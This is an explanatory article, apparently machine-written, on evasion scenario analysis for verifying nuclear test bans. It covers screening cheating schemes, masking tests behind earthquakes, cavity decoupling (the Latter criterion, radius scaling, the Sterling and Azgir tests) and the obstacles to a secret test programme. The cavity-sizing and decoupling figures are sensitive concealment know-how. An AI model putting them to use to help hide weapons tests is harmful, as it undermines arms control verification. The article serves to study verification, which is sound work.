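# Evasion scenario analysis in arms control verification: from hidden nuclear tests to AI agreements

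## What evasion scenario analysis is and how schemes are screened

Evasion scenario analysis is a way of judging whether an arms control agreement can be verified. Analysts imagine a state that has decided to break the agreement in secret and work out the best way it could do so. They then ask whether the other parties would still catch it, or at least make the attempt look too risky. Much of the method comes from the debate over banning nuclear tests, in which researchers have proposed ways to cheat since 1959. Analysts later applied it to chemical weapons, mobile missiles and biological weapons, and more recently to proposed agreements to limit AI development.

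An evasion scenario is a specified way in which a party could violate the agreement while trying to avoid detection. The evader is the state assumed to be cheating, and the monitor is the state or international body trying to catch it. The verification regime is all the declarations, inspections, sensors and intelligence that bear on compliance. A state's own satellites, sensors and other intelligence systems, which diplomats call national technical means, need no help from the other side. The rest of the regime depends on consent, and inspections are the main example. A routine inspection is a scheduled visit to a site that a party has declared. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a suspected site, declared or not, at another party's request.

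Treaty negotiators decide how far a challenge inspection can reach. In the talks on a chemical weapons ban, the Reagan administration asked for inspections "anywhere, anyplace, without a right of refusal". While the talks were still under way, the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, expected the final treaty to fall considerably short of that. An analyst therefore has to test an evasion scenario against the inspections a treaty actually grants.

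Evasion scenario analysis is necessary because a sensor's performance against an open violation is a poor guide to its performance against a hidden one. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, gives figures for both cases. Underground explosions send seismic waves through the Earth, as earthquakes do. Stations outside the Soviet Union could identify an ordinary underground test down to a yield of about one kiloton, the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT. Once the study allowed for deliberate concealment, the same stations could monitor a treaty with high confidence only down to about ten kilotons.

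Experts disagreed about how much of that difference a better regime could recover. With stations inside the Soviet Union and strict treaty rules on testing, most of the experts consulted by the Office of Technology Assessment thought a limit of around five kilotons could be monitored, but opinions ranged from one kiloton to ten. Six years earlier, the seismologists Sykes and Evernden had been more confident. In *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (1982), they wrote that they were certain a feasible network could soon detect a secret programme of tests as small as one kiloton, even against extreme efforts at evasion.

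### The steps of an analysis

Evasion scenario analysis starts from the assumption that countries would cheat if they felt sure enough of not being caught. The Office of Technology Assessment called this a "cautious working hypothesis" that each country usually holds about the others. Countries use it for planning, without accusing anyone of cheating. The analysis then proceeds in five steps.

1. Name the prohibited gain. Under a test ban this is the knowledge a state would get from a nuclear explosion above some yield. Without a defined gain, nobody can say whether a scheme is worth its cost.
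2. List the routes to that gain, including the far-fetched ones.
3. Screen the list, dropping the schemes that could not work or that no government would have reason to try.
4. Measure the survivors: how much of the signal each one can hide, and what detection probability (the chance that the monitor notices the violation and recognises it as one) remains afterwards.
5. Judge the regime against the worst scheme still standing.

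The middle steps rely mostly on physics and engineering, but the last one is partly political. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, deciding that a monitoring system is inadequate means making a political judgment that the treaty's risks outweigh its benefits. The Stimson Center drew a similar distinction for chemical weapons. Intelligence professionals advise on which provisions they can monitor easily and which only with great difficulty. Whether the treaty is "verifiable" then depends on assumptions about the other parties' motives, the military use of cheating and the possible responses to a violation, so two people who accept the same detection probability can still disagree about the treaty.

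### Listing and screening: the 1988 catalogue

In 1976, Jack Evernden of the US Geological Survey published an early systematic survey of evasion schemes in three parts. The first, *Study of seismological evasion. I. General discussion of various evasion schemes*, examined each scheme from both the evader's and the monitor's point of view. Evernden set the analysis in the Soviet Union, reasoning that the country was so large and geologically complex that every proposed scheme had to be discussed somewhere in it. This choice made the list of schemes long and tied the results to Soviet geology, earthquakes and distances.

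Twelve years later the Office of Technology Assessment worked through a similar list, again with the Soviet Union as the test case. It considered a scheme credible only if it was technically feasible and would give the cheating country a worthwhile advantage. The second criterion is much more subjective than the first because the monitor has to guess how another government weighs gain against risk.

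The most exotic scenario was a test behind the sun or in deep space. One or two spacecraft would carry a nuclear device and instruments, which would record the explosion and later send the data back to Earth. Some specialists thought this technically and economically feasible. Others thought that what a state could learn from the test would not justify its sophistication, risk and uncertainty. Discovery would also have serious consequences, because the test would unambiguously violate several treaties. The study identified two remedies if the scheme ever became a serious worry. One was to put satellites in orbit around the sun to detect the explosion's radiation, which would be expensive. The other was an agreement to inspect the rare vehicles that go into deep space, an example of a simple treaty clause replacing an expensive sensor.

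Another idea was to make a nuclear test look like an earthquake. Seismologists distinguish the two partly by comparing two magnitudes, one measured from waves that travel through the Earth's interior with a period of about one second, and the other from surface waves with a period of about 20 seconds. Sykes and Evernden explained that a shallow earthquake produces 20-second surface waves at least several times larger than those from an explosion of the same energy. An evader might imitate an earthquake's magnitudes by firing a series of explosions over a few seconds. The Office of Technology Assessment dismissed this because it works only if the analyst measures the one-second waves over a single cycle, and measuring several cycles reveals the explosion. The imitation also works only over a certain range of distances, so a network with stations near and far would detect it, and analysts could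 apply other tests to the large signals.

A third proposal was to set off the explosion in a non-spherical cavity, which might focus the seismic waves away from the monitor's stations. Such a cavity muffles the explosion no better than a sphere of the same volume, and perhaps worse. The monitor also has stations in many directions, so waves steered away from one may arrive stronger at another.

Soft ground muffles an explosion better. The air-filled pores in dry alluvium (loose sediment laid down by rivers) absorb much of the energy. But the Soviet Union had no known thick deposits of dry alluvium, and large areas of the country lay under permafrost, which carries seismic waves well. The deposits that did exist might muffle a test of up to one or two kilotons, so the scheme passed screening only for very small yields. Even then, the ground could sink afterwards and leave a visible crater.

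Two other schemes proved more plausible when screened. An evader could set off the device in a large underground cavity, which greatly weakens the seismic waves, or use a large industrial blast to hide or explain away the signal. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that combining the two would be a real challenge for a monitoring network at yields of a few kilotons. It found no credible scheme above ten kilotons.

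The space test was the only scheme rejected mainly on the second half of the standard, the worth of the advantage. The others failed on feasibility, either wholly or at most yields, and feasibility was always judged against a particular network in a particular country. Screening results of this kind can therefore become outdated. The result for soft ground would differ for a state with deep dry alluvium, and the result for imitation earthquakes would differ for a monitor with few stations.

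Later work added to the list and confirmed some of the rejections. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a study by the US national academies, traced the imitation scheme to a time when analysts identified events from waves of only two periods. It found that the scheme fails against modern digital recordings, which cover a broad range of periods. The study also considered two other schemes: packing carbon into the cavity to absorb energy, which had failed in very small US tests decades earlier, and testing in the rubble left by an earlier nuclear explosion. Monitors know where all the sizeable rubble zones are, and broken rock is likely to let radioactive gases escape. Yet a report from the old Soviet test site in Kazakhstan described seismic waves about ten times smaller than expected from an explosion close to the site of an earlier one. The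 National Research Council thought this reduction too modest to be a significant problem, but still recommended simulations and non-nuclear experiments to explore it.

### A worked case: hiding a test in an earthquake

The remaining scheme on the 1988 list is the most extensively documented. An evader would wait for a large earthquake and set off the device during it or shortly after. The explosion's fastest seismic waves, called P waves, would then reach the monitor's stations while the ground was still shaking from the earthquake. Seismologists call this trailing vibration the coda.

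Researchers first estimated how often earthquakes could hide a nuclear test. Filson (1973), in *On Estimating the Effect of Asian Earthquake Codas*, considered explosions at the same locations as earthquakes in Kamchatka and the Kuril Islands, on the Soviet Pacific coast. Filson used the detection capability of LASA, a large array of seismometers in Montana, to estimate how long each earthquake would mask an explosion, and then the total time between 1961 and 1972 in which an explosion of a given size could have gone undetected. The region was a natural choice because about three quarters of the earthquakes in and near the Soviet Union happen there, according to Sykes and Evernden, so an evader would have had few other places to hide a test near an earthquake. Evernden's *Study of seismological evasion. Part III* also analysed how well several different seismic networks could limit the use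 of codas for evasion.

*Seismological evasion*, a 1985 technical report by two US contractors, R and D Associates and Rondout Associates, defines success for each side. It counts a station as having detected the explosion when the explosion's signal is larger than the earthquake's coda at that moment. The evader succeeds if the probability of detection at three or more stations is less than 0.1, and the monitor succeeds if it is 0.9.

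Stations lie at different distances and in different directions, so the explosion's waves reach some of them late, after the earthquake's coda has died down. To stay hidden at those stations too, the explosion has to be considerably smaller in seismic magnitude than the earthquake. The report first calculated the necessary reduction from the average behaviour of explosions and codas. It then lowered the explosion's magnitude, and therefore its yield, further to keep the evader safe, because a real coda may fade faster than average and a real explosion may send out stronger waves than expected.

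A simple calculation gives a feel for the distance between the two standards. Suppose that a network has ten stations and that each has the same independent chance *q* of detecting the explosion. The probability that at least three detect it is

P = 1 − (1 − q)¹⁰ − 10q(1 − q)⁹ − 45q²(1 − q)⁸

For P to stay below 0.1, *q* has to stay below about 0.12. For P to reach 0.9, *q* has to reach about 0.45. Real stations are not independent, since a coda that fades early may expose the explosion at several of them at once, but the example shows how wide the range between these two values of *q* is. If each station has a 30 per cent chance of detecting an explosion, the evader cannot count on hiding it, but the monitor cannot promise to find it either.

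The two standards therefore give two thresholds for the same network, a smaller yield that an evader could expect to hide and a larger one that the monitor could expect to catch. A sceptic of the treaty will quote the larger figure and a supporter the smaller, and both will be right about the seismology. The Office of Technology Assessment described the same asymmetry without numbers, noting that a slight chance of detection may deter cheating, while high confidence that any cheating would be detected requires a far stricter standard. Repeated testing widens the difference. If each test has an independent 0.1 chance of being discovered, an evader who conducts seven has slightly less than an even chance of keeping them all secret.

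By 1988, the scheme of hiding a nuclear test behind an earthquake had two known problems. Seismologists cannot reliably predict the time, place and size of an earthquake in the short term, so an evader could not plan a test around one near its test site. In practice, the evader would have to use a large earthquake some distance away. But explosions produce higher-frequency waves than earthquakes do, so a monitor can often filter out the low frequencies to remove a distant earthquake from the record and leave the explosion visible.

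The Office of Technology Assessment illustrated this with a recording made in Norway. Waves from a large earthquake in the eastern Soviet Union arrive about a minute before those from a Soviet nuclear test in Kazakhstan with a yield of only about half a kiloton. The earthquake hides the test when the standard low-frequency filter is used, but the test is plainly visible with a filter that passes higher frequencies. The situation is close to what an evader would try to create, although nobody staged it as an evasion exercise.

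On this evidence, the study concluded that hiding a test in an earthquake was no longer a credible threat above five to ten kilotons. It did not extend that conclusion to smaller explosions, because high-frequency waves weaken with distance and stations outside the Soviet Union might not always detect them. Ruling out the scheme at lower yields might require stations inside the country.

Stations closer to the places of interest later supplied much of what was missing. The National Research Council put the threshold at roughly 20 tons of explosive yield for regional monitoring, at distances under about 1,600 kilometres, and roughly 200 tons for global monitoring from much farther away. It listed hiding a test in an earthquake among the unsuccessful proposals. Filtering separates the two signals by frequency, arrays of seismometers separate them by direction and speed, and regional stations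 record the explosion from close by. After putting a device in the ground, an evader would also still typically have to wait years for a suitable earthquake, and would then have very little time to establish that one had happened.

That conclusion stood for more than a decade before researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory tested it directly. In *Signals of Explosions in Earthquakes*, Carmichael, Delbridge and Alfaro-Diaz (2025) scaled down recordings of real explosions in Nevada to imitate smaller ones, then added them to a seismic array's records of either ordinary background noise or earthquake signals. They searched the combined records with a detector that looks for signals matching a known explosion at the same place. The detection rate for a buried 1.7-ton explosion was 0.97 in background noise and 0.37 in earthquake interference. The earthquakes occurred within 100 seconds of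 the explosion and about 250 kilometres from it, according to the Seismological Society of America's *Could Seismic Signals from Earthquakes Mask the Signals of an Underground Explosion?* (2025).

The result weakens the general claim that earthquakes cannot mask explosions, but it is of limited use to an evader. The explosion was nearly 300 times smaller than the half-kiloton test in the Norwegian recording, and about a twelfth of the National Research Council's regional threshold. The Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Can earthquakes hide underground explosions?* (2025) says that for masking to succeed, the explosion must be so small that only one array could detect it anyway, and no radioactive traces may leak out. Under the 1985 criteria, which are based on detection at three or more stations, an explosion that only one array can detect would be a success for the evader even without an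 earthquake.

In a 2026 comment, the seismologist Paul Richards raised two objections, one about the size of the explosions and the other that an earthquake and an explosion would seldom coincide by chance. Carmichael, Delbridge and Alfaro‐Diaz replied that their 2025 article had measured the chance that the detector fails when an earthquake and an explosion coincide. The chance that the two coincide and the detector also fails is that figure multiplied by the probability of a coincidence, and they agreed that such coincidences appear to be rare.

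Neither figure is quite right for evasion analysis, because an evader can keep a device ready and wait for the coincidence, so a small probability only means a long delay. The questions are then how much masking time nature provides, which Filson had studied in 1973, and whether the result would be worth the wait, which is the second half of the credibility test. Carmichael and colleagues took no position on what a 1.7-ton explosion would be worth to whoever set it off.

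## How a cavity muffles a nuclear explosion

Testing in a large underground cavity was one of the few evasion schemes to survive the 1988 screening. Seismologists call the cavity's muffling effect decoupling. The decoupling factor is how many times smaller the seismic waves are than those from a tamped explosion (one packed tightly in rock) of the same yield. According to the National Research Council, decoupling has come up repeatedly for 50 years as one of the main obstacles to verifying a ban on underground tests. Much of the argument has been about the size of the factor. Theorists estimated it at several hundred in 1959, and experiments later lowered the estimate to about 70.

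### The theory reaches the test-ban talks

In the summer of 1958, scientists from East and West met in Geneva at the Conference of Experts and designed an international network of control posts to police a test ban. The physicist Hans Bethe, who favoured a ban, presented a paper there on explosions in large cavities and concluded that the cavities would not muffle the seismic signal.

*Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) describes how that conclusion was overturned. Edward Teller, a physicist who opposed a test ban, wanted to persuade President Eisenhower's Science Advisory Committee that the network was inadequate. The committee was due to visit the Livermore weapons laboratory in California in January 1959, so Teller asked colleagues there and at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, how a clever violator might escape the network. Some suggestions were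 fanciful, such as setting off the device inside a porous container resembling an eggshell, or inside one that expanded like a lung.

Shortly before the visit, Albert Latter of RAND reexamined the cavities Bethe had considered. He found no mistake in Bethe's calculations, but saw that they did not apply if the cavity was large enough for the surrounding rock to stay elastic, springing back after the blast instead of breaking or flowing. Such a cavity might make the signal several hundred times smaller. Teller dropped the other schemes and presented only this one. The committee, including Bethe, immediately accepted the theory in general terms.

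Latter and three colleagues set out the idea in RAND report R-348, dated 30 March 1959. A government panel on seismic detection, led by the geophysicist Lloyd Berkner, had reviewed it earlier that month. Latter told the panel that a cavity would muffle an explosion by a factor of about 300, and Bethe estimated 700. Berkner sent the panel's secret analysis to James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, in *Memorandum From Berkner to Killian*. The panel assumed that the Geneva network could detect tamped explosions of five kilotons and above. With a factor of 700, the network could miss a 3.5-megaton explosion in a cavity.

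The panel did not regard that as a practical threat, because of the size and cost of the cavity. It estimated that a cavity for only seven kilotons would have a volume of about a million cubic metres and cost four to seven million dollars to wash out of salt. It also listed gaps in the theory. For example, explosions in the open air ought to disturb the ground less than explosions in a cavity, yet the ground shock observed from them was about 30 times stronger than the shock calculated for a cavity. The panel called for experiments with chemical explosives, leading up to nuclear ones.

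The findings that the government published in June 1959 mentioned only a reduction "by a factor of ten or more". Jacobson and Stein call this a grossly misleading understatement, although they allow that the panel may have been cautious because nobody had tested the theory. The government kept the theory from the public until December, partly because it feared teaching the Soviet Union how to cheat. Opponents of a test ban therefore had to argue from other seismic data, although their real worry was decoupling, and supporters could not address that worry because nobody was free to raise it publicly.

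By the summer of 1959, officials were calling the scheme the "Latter Hole". The name appears in a top-secret memorandum, listed among that year's documents in the State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*, in which Killian proposed discussing the scheme in the test-ban talks. Bethe and Latter presented the theory to Soviet scientists in Geneva that December. Bethe had to admit that the 1958 calculations were "not correct", and later recalled feeling "deeply embarrassed" because the presentation implied that the Russians might cheat on a massive scale. The Soviet scientists first tried to refute the theory, then conceded it, but maintained that nobody had shown it would work in practice. Their objection was reasonable, since the only experimental evidence at the meeting came from small British explosions of TNT. The American test series, Cowboy, began on 17 December, the day before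 the scientists dispersed.

They dispersed without agreement, partly because of decoupling. The two sides also disagreed about the seismic records of American tests in 1958 and about which suspicious events inspectors could visit. In February 1960, the United States proposed a ban in stages, which would at first cover only underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75. Because this limit applied to the seismic signal and not to the yield, a muffled test that stayed below it would have been legal. The Soviet delegate, Semen Tsarapkin, objected that the proposal invited a renewed arms race. The treaty that the two countries and Britain signed in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground.

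Latter, meanwhile, had become more confident. In *Concealment of Underground Explosions* (1960), he reported that construction engineers thought it feasible to build a cavity of the size needed to hide a 100-kiloton explosion from the Geneva network. He also argued that a 20-kiloton explosion could escape detection in a cavity no bigger than some that already existed.

### What happens to the energy

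A tamped explosion begins in a hole of negligible size. The blast melts and crushes the nearest rock and strains the rock beyond it past its elastic limit, so that it flows outward permanently and leaves a much larger hole. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the size of the low-frequency seismic waves is roughly proportional to the volume of this new space.

In a large cavity, the same energy mostly heats the gas and raises its pressure. The pressure may reach 100 times that of the atmosphere, but this is far lower than the pressure on rock that touches a tamped device. If the rock stays within its elastic limit, the cavity wall moves outward slightly and springs back to its original position. Seismologists then call the explosion fully decoupled. It still sends out seismic waves, but a larger cavity would not weaken the low-frequency ones any further.

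Rock is strong when something squeezes it and weak when something pulls it apart. The weight of the overlying rock squeezes the walls of a cavity, while the hot gas pushes them outward and tends to stretch them. The Latter criterion is a rule for keeping the walls in compression. It limits the gas pressure on the wall to half the pressure from the weight of the rock above:

P ≤ ½ρgh

Here *ρ* is the average density of the rock, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *h* the depth of the cavity. Salt has a density of about 2,200 kilograms per cubic metre, so at a depth of one kilometre the limit is about 11 million pascals, or a little over 100 atmospheres. The National Research Council computed roughly the same pressure for a one-kiloton explosion in a salt cavity with a radius of 25 metres at that depth.

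The size of cavity for other yields follows from this case. The gas pressure depends on the energy released per cubic metre, so twice the yield needs twice the volume. The radius therefore grows with the cube root of the yield. For a cavity in salt near that depth,

R ≈ 25 × Y^(1/3)

where *R* is the radius in metres and *Y* is the yield in kilotons. The apparent yield, meaning the yield of the tamped explosion that would produce the same low-frequency signal, is the true yield divided by the decoupling factor.

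The cube root of five is about 1.71, so a five-kiloton test needs a cavity with a radius of about 43 metres and a volume of roughly 330,000 cubic metres. With a decoupling factor of 70, the explosion produces a seismic signal like that of a tamped explosion of about 70 tons. That is between the National Research Council's thresholds of 20 tons for regional stations and 200 tons for distant ones. The radius is uncertain. Elsewhere, the National Research Council gives a diameter of 73 metres for the same yield in salt, which would reduce the volume by more than a third.

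### Less muffling at high frequencies

The decoupling factor of 70 applies only to low-frequency waves. Every explosion has a corner frequency, above which its waves weaken rapidly, and more compact sources have higher corner frequencies. The National Research Council reproduced calculations for two ten-kiloton explosions, with corner frequencies of 2 hertz (cycles per second) for the tamped one and 12.5 hertz for the decoupled one. Between these frequencies, the tamped explosion's waves weaken while the decoupled explosion's waves stay close to full strength, so the calculated factor falls from about 70 at low frequencies to about 15 at 10 hertz.

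Experimental records show a similar decline. The Office of Technology Assessment used data from a pair of American nuclear tests, scaled to one kiloton, and found that the factor began to drop at 6 to 8 hertz and fell to about 7 at 20 hertz. The drop comes at lower frequencies for larger explosions, so 12-hertz waves from the five-kiloton test would be only about seven times weaker than those from a tamped test.

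*Sterling revisited* strengthened this argument by correcting an earlier analysis of the decoupled test in the pair. The first analysts had found a corner frequency near 10 hertz, a quarter of what the simplest theory predicted. *Sterling revisited* found that they had not accounted properly for noise, and that the experiment agreed almost perfectly with the theory. The higher corner frequency helps the monitor, because the waves from the cavity stay strong over a wider range of frequencies.

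Higher-frequency waves help reveal a muffled explosion only if stations are close enough to record them. In 1959, Berkner's panel assumed that the Geneva network would have to rely on stations more than 2,000 kilometres away, which could easily receive only frequencies below 1 hertz, where a cavity muffles best. The panel estimated that auxiliary stations 170 kilometres apart, recording at around 10 hertz, would halve the theoretical muffling factor to 350 for a signal resembling that of a one-kiloton explosion. According to the National Research Council, modern stations often record up to 20 hertz in regions that carry seismic waves well, including most of Russia and all of North Korea.

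### From 300 to 70

The Cowboy experiments used chemical explosives in a salt mine near Winnfield, Louisiana. The experimenters fired charges of 20 to 2,000 pounds in two spherical cavities, about 3.7 and 9.1 metres across and some 240 metres underground. *Use of Large Cavities to Reduce Seismic Waves from Underground Explosions* (Herbst, Werth and Springer, 1961) lists eight shots in the cavities and nine tamped shots for comparison. *Seismic Decoupling for Explosions in Spherical Cavities* describes measurements at distances of up to 100 kilometres, which confirmed that decoupling occurs.

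The size of the effect was harder to settle. Latter reported that a tamped explosion in salt produced a signal about 120 times larger than an equal charge in a sufficiently large salt cavity, yet he still considered 300 the best estimate for judging the Geneva network. The two figures are based on tamped explosions in different rock. Herbst, Werth and Springer explained that the figure of 300 came from dividing the measured signal of Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton tamped explosion in Nevada tuff, a soft volcanic rock, by the calculated signal of an explosion of the same yield in a salt cavity. Latter reasoned that a tamped explosion's signal would be two or three times weaker in salt than in tuff, which accounts for the difference between 120 and 300.

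This comparison made some sense in 1960, because the Americans had based their expectations of the network on explosions in tuff. But part of the reduction it attributed to the cavity came from the choice of rock, and an evader could have achieved that part without excavating a cavity.

The Cowboy figure was also too high. Analysts later realised that chemical explosives work less efficiently in a large cavity than when tamped, so some of the weakness of the signal came from the explosive and would not occur with a nuclear device. After correcting for this, the Office of Technology Assessment put the Cowboy result at about 70. The reduction from 300 to 70 combines a factor of about 2.5 for the change of rock and a factor of about 1.7 for the behaviour of chemical explosives.

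A nuclear experiment gave nearly the same answer. The United States first set off Salmon, a tamped explosion of 5.3 kilotons, in a salt dome in Mississippi. The explosion left a roughly spherical cavity with a radius of about 17 metres. In 1966, more than two years later, the United States fired a 0.38-kiloton device called Sterling inside that cavity. A comparison of the two explosions, adjusted for yield, gave a decoupling factor of about 72. A computer calculation just before the Sterling test had predicted about 125.

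The Sterling explosion put 1.8 times as much pressure on the cavity wall as the Latter criterion allows, and the salt behaved inelastically out to about 80 metres. The National Research Council nevertheless accepted a later re-examination by Denny and Goodman, who found that the explosion was nearly fully decoupled and that a larger cavity would not have raised the decoupling factor much above 70.

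The evidence from Mill Yard, a small American nuclear test in 1985, is less clear. The device exploded in a hemispherical cavity, about 11 metres in radius, in Nevada tuff. The Office of Technology Assessment compared it with a tamped explosion called Diamond Beech and reported that the decoupling factor was "again 70", but the National Research Council called the amount of decoupling uncertain.

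The second reading is safer. In discussing the high-frequency data, the Office of Technology Assessment itself noted that the tamped explosion was 100 times larger, that the two explosions took place at different locations, and that the instruments were close by. Any factor drawn from such a pair depends on how the analyst corrects for differences in size and place. Mill Yard's cavity was also tiny. By the National Research Council's comparison, fully decoupling one kiloton in the same rock would take 96 times the volume, so the cavity could have fully decoupled only about ten tons. Sterling therefore remains the only well-measured nuclear explosion that was close to fully decoupled, and its yield was well under a kiloton.

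Even so, few experts now dispute the principle. An article in the American Physical Society's newsletter Forum on Physics & Society called the theory "undeniably correct" and treated the construction of the cavity as the remaining issue. Construction is also the difficulty with Latter's 100-kiloton claim. With the factor lowered to 70, an explosion of that size would look like one of about 1.4 kilotons, still below the five kilotons that Berkner's panel assumed the Geneva network could detect. But by the radius rule, the cavity would have to be more than 230 metres across, and the Office of Technology Assessment thought the largest stable, air-filled cavity anyone could reasonably create would fully decouple no more than about ten kilotons.

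### Cavities too small for the yield

An evader could save a great deal of digging by using a cavity smaller than the rule requires and accepting less muffling. Specialists call such an explosion overdriven, or partially decoupled. Latter reported that in the Cowboy tests decoupling persisted beyond the rock's elastic limit, where some had expected it to vanish immediately. A 1,000-pound charge in the smaller cavity exceeded the elastic condition by a factor of about 15, yet the decoupling factor fell only from 120 to about 30. A second charge, twice as large, cut it to about half that. This was the basis for the claim that a 20-kiloton device could go unnoticed in a cavity meant for one or two kilotons.

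Latter, Martinelli and colleagues (1960) calculated in *The effect of plasticity on decoupling of underground explosions* that for nuclear explosions in overdriven cavities about a kilometre deep in a material like salt, the decoupling factor would be no smaller than in the overdriven Cowboy shots and might be appreciably larger.

The Soviet Union tested this expectation at Azgir, in what is now Kazakhstan. In 1971, it set off a tamped explosion of 64 kilotons in a salt dome there, leaving a cavity about 74 metres across at a depth of about 1,000 metres. In 1976, it fired a second device, of 8 to 10 kilotons, inside that cavity. By the radius rule, the cavity could fully decouple only about 3.2 kilotons, so the second explosion was two and a half to three times the limit.

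The decoupling factor follows from the seismic magnitudes, which were 6.06 for the first explosion and 4.06 for the second. Magnitude is a logarithmic scale on which each unit stands for a tenfold change in the size of the waves, so the second explosion's waves were 100 times smaller. Some of that reduction came from its lower yield. If the size of the waves is proportional to the yield, as in the National Research Council's own figures for Azgir, then

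decoupling factor = 100 × (Y ÷ 64)

where *Y* is the yield of the second explosion in kilotons. The result is 12.5 for 8 kilotons and 15.6 for 10 kilotons, which agrees with the National Research Council's range of 12 to 15. Stations as far away as Canada recorded the explosion, and news reports at the time said that analysts promptly identified it as a decoupled nuclear test.

Azgir was much less overdriven than the Cowboy shots, but its decoupling factor was about half that of the 1,000-pound charge, even though nuclear explosions were expected to decouple at least as well as chemical ones. Part of the difference may come from Latter's Cowboy figures, which predate the correction for chemical explosives. In any case, the 20-kiloton claim does not hold. Even with Azgir's factor of 15, such an explosion would look like a tamped one of about 1.3 kilotons, more than six times the 200-ton threshold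 for distant stations today. In a cavity made for one or two kilotons, it would also be far more overdriven than Azgir was.

Decades later, two groups made the same mistake with computer models. They adjusted their codes to reproduce Sterling's factor of 72, but the codes then gave factors of 50 to 65 for Azgir, about four times too high. The National Research Council thought the likely cause was the strength assumed for the salt. Modellers take the salt's properties from laboratory samples or undisturbed salt, but the salt around a real cavity has already been through a nuclear explosion or mining with water. A fully decoupled explosion hardly tests this assumption, because the rock stays nearly elastic. When the cavity is too small for full decoupling, the result depends on how the rock yields, which the models represent least well.

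An evader who relied on the factors from the codes would have expected the 1976 explosion to look like a tamped one of 120 to 200 tons, at or below what distant stations can now detect. Its actual signal matched a tamped explosion of about 640 tons.

The muffling also changes steeply with the size of the cavity, so a small misjudgment has a large effect. The National Research Council found that in salt the muffling factor drops precipitously as the pressure on the wall rises from two to four times the Latter criterion. A small cavity can even make the signal stronger than no cavity would. The Office of Technology Assessment showed that for a one-kiloton explosion, the seismic waves grow stronger as the cavity's radius increases to about two metres, because less energy goes into melting rock and more into the waves. They become weaker than those of a tamped explosion only when the radius exceeds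 about four metres.

An evader planning a test of several kilotons would therefore have to rely on one small success, the Sterling test, and on codes that failed on the only larger case. The National Research Council concluded that such a state would have to either make very conservative assumptions about the muffling or give up the scheme.

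## Whether a whole secret test programme could work

An evader who uses a cavity to muffle an explosion also has to find suitable rock, dig in secret, trap the radioactive gas and keep a large workforce quiet, usually for several tests. These steps form the evasion path, which runs from the decision to cheat to a usable result. A failure at any step can expose the whole programme.

In *CTBT Monitoring Capability* (2002), a National Academy of Sciences committee listed ten questions that anyone planning to evade the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) by testing in a cavity would have to answer. The 1996 treaty bans all nuclear explosions but still needs nine more ratifications to enter into force. Some of the questions had easy answers. For example, thick salt exists in Russia and the United States, and engineers know ways to hide excavated material. On other questions, specialists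 confidently said they could overcome the problem. The committee thought the real issue was "whether the scenario as a whole can be made to work". Ten years later, the National Research Council expanded the list, with separate questions for salt and hard rock.

### The obstacles

Geology limits where an evader can dig. Large, deep cavities are easiest to make in salt, but North Korea has no known deposits, and the National Research Council found no salt thick enough at the Russian, Chinese, Indian or Pakistani test sites. A state that wants to test in salt therefore needs a new site, away from its existing tunnels and guards. Most thick salt also lies where earthquakes are rare and mines do not use large blasts, so even a weak signal attracts attention. Eight cavities left by Soviet nuclear explosions could fully decouple a kiloton or more, but all are in Kazakhstan or Uzbekistan, so Russia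 lost control of them when the Soviet Union broke up.

Depth is also a constraint, because a shallow cavity may leak and salt slowly flows into an air-filled cavity much deeper than about a kilometre, closing it. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union made 15 cavities at depths of 900 to 1,100 metres near Astrakhan to store gas condensate. Most, perhaps all, closed within several years.

Larger yields need larger cavities, which are harder to excavate unnoticed. The council gives a diameter of 73 metres for five kilotons in salt, which is a volume of about 200,000 cubic metres. Washing out a cavity that size takes about 1.4 million cubic metres of fresh water, seven times its volume, and leaves a similar quantity of brine to dispose of. The evader then has to pump the cavity dry, because brine would prevent it from muffling the explosion. Commercial operators avoid emptying large cavities because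 the cavities may collapse. In hard rock, the waste is broken stone, which is probably harder to hide than brine. Satellite radar may also reveal small movements of the ground above.

Radioactive gas is a separate problem, because a cavity weakens the seismic waves without reducing the radioactive material. Containment methods that work for tamped explosions mostly do not apply in a cavity, and cracks in hard rock do not heal afterwards. The National Academy of Sciences cited Russian papers reporting that every underground test at the Arctic site of Novaya Zemlya released radioactivity, as did about half of those at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The Soviet Union was not trying to hide those tests, so a secret tester would presumably take more care, but would also be using a less familiar method.

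The evader has to choose the size of the cavity before knowing the yield. If the device is more powerful than expected, the cavity will be too small and will muffle the larger explosion much less effectively. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, give the American example of Coulomb-C, a 1957 safety test that unexpectedly released 500 tons. New designs are the most useful to test, but their yields are also the hardest to predict.

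Miners, weapons scientists and everyone who needs the results must all keep a test programme secret, and it can be discovered before any explosion. In 1977, American intelligence missed apparent preparations for a South African test in the Kalahari, but the Soviet Union spotted them and told the United States, and the actions that followed stopped work at the site.

Finally, developing a weapon usually takes a series of tests, each with its own chance of leaking gas or producing too strong a signal. The committee allowed that a state that had obtained a proven design from a more advanced country might need only one test, to confirm that it had followed the plans correctly.

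### From seven kilotons to one or two

The National Academy of Sciences committee judged that the treaty's International Monitoring System, a worldwide network of sensors, could reliably detect and identify a tamped explosion of 100 tons in hard rock anywhere in Europe, Asia, North Africa or North America. It multiplied that yield by a decoupling factor of 70 to calculate that an evader could hide at most seven kilotons from seismic detection alone. The committee called that figure implausible because the evader would have to overcome so many obstacles at once. It concluded that nobody could reliably hide an explosion larger than one or two kilotons.

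The committee did not derive the lower figure step by step, and it acknowledged that specialists had found it difficult to agree on any particular yield. But other numbers in the same assessment give nearly the same limit without counting obstacles, so the limit has more support than the argument about obstacles that the committee gave for it. The committee's map showed detection thresholds of 30 to 60 tons across most of Europe, Asia and northern Africa, which reduces the seven kilotons to between 2.1 and 4.2. Keeping the 100-ton threshold but using the decoupling factors of 10 to 30 typical of chemical explosions gives one to three kilotons.

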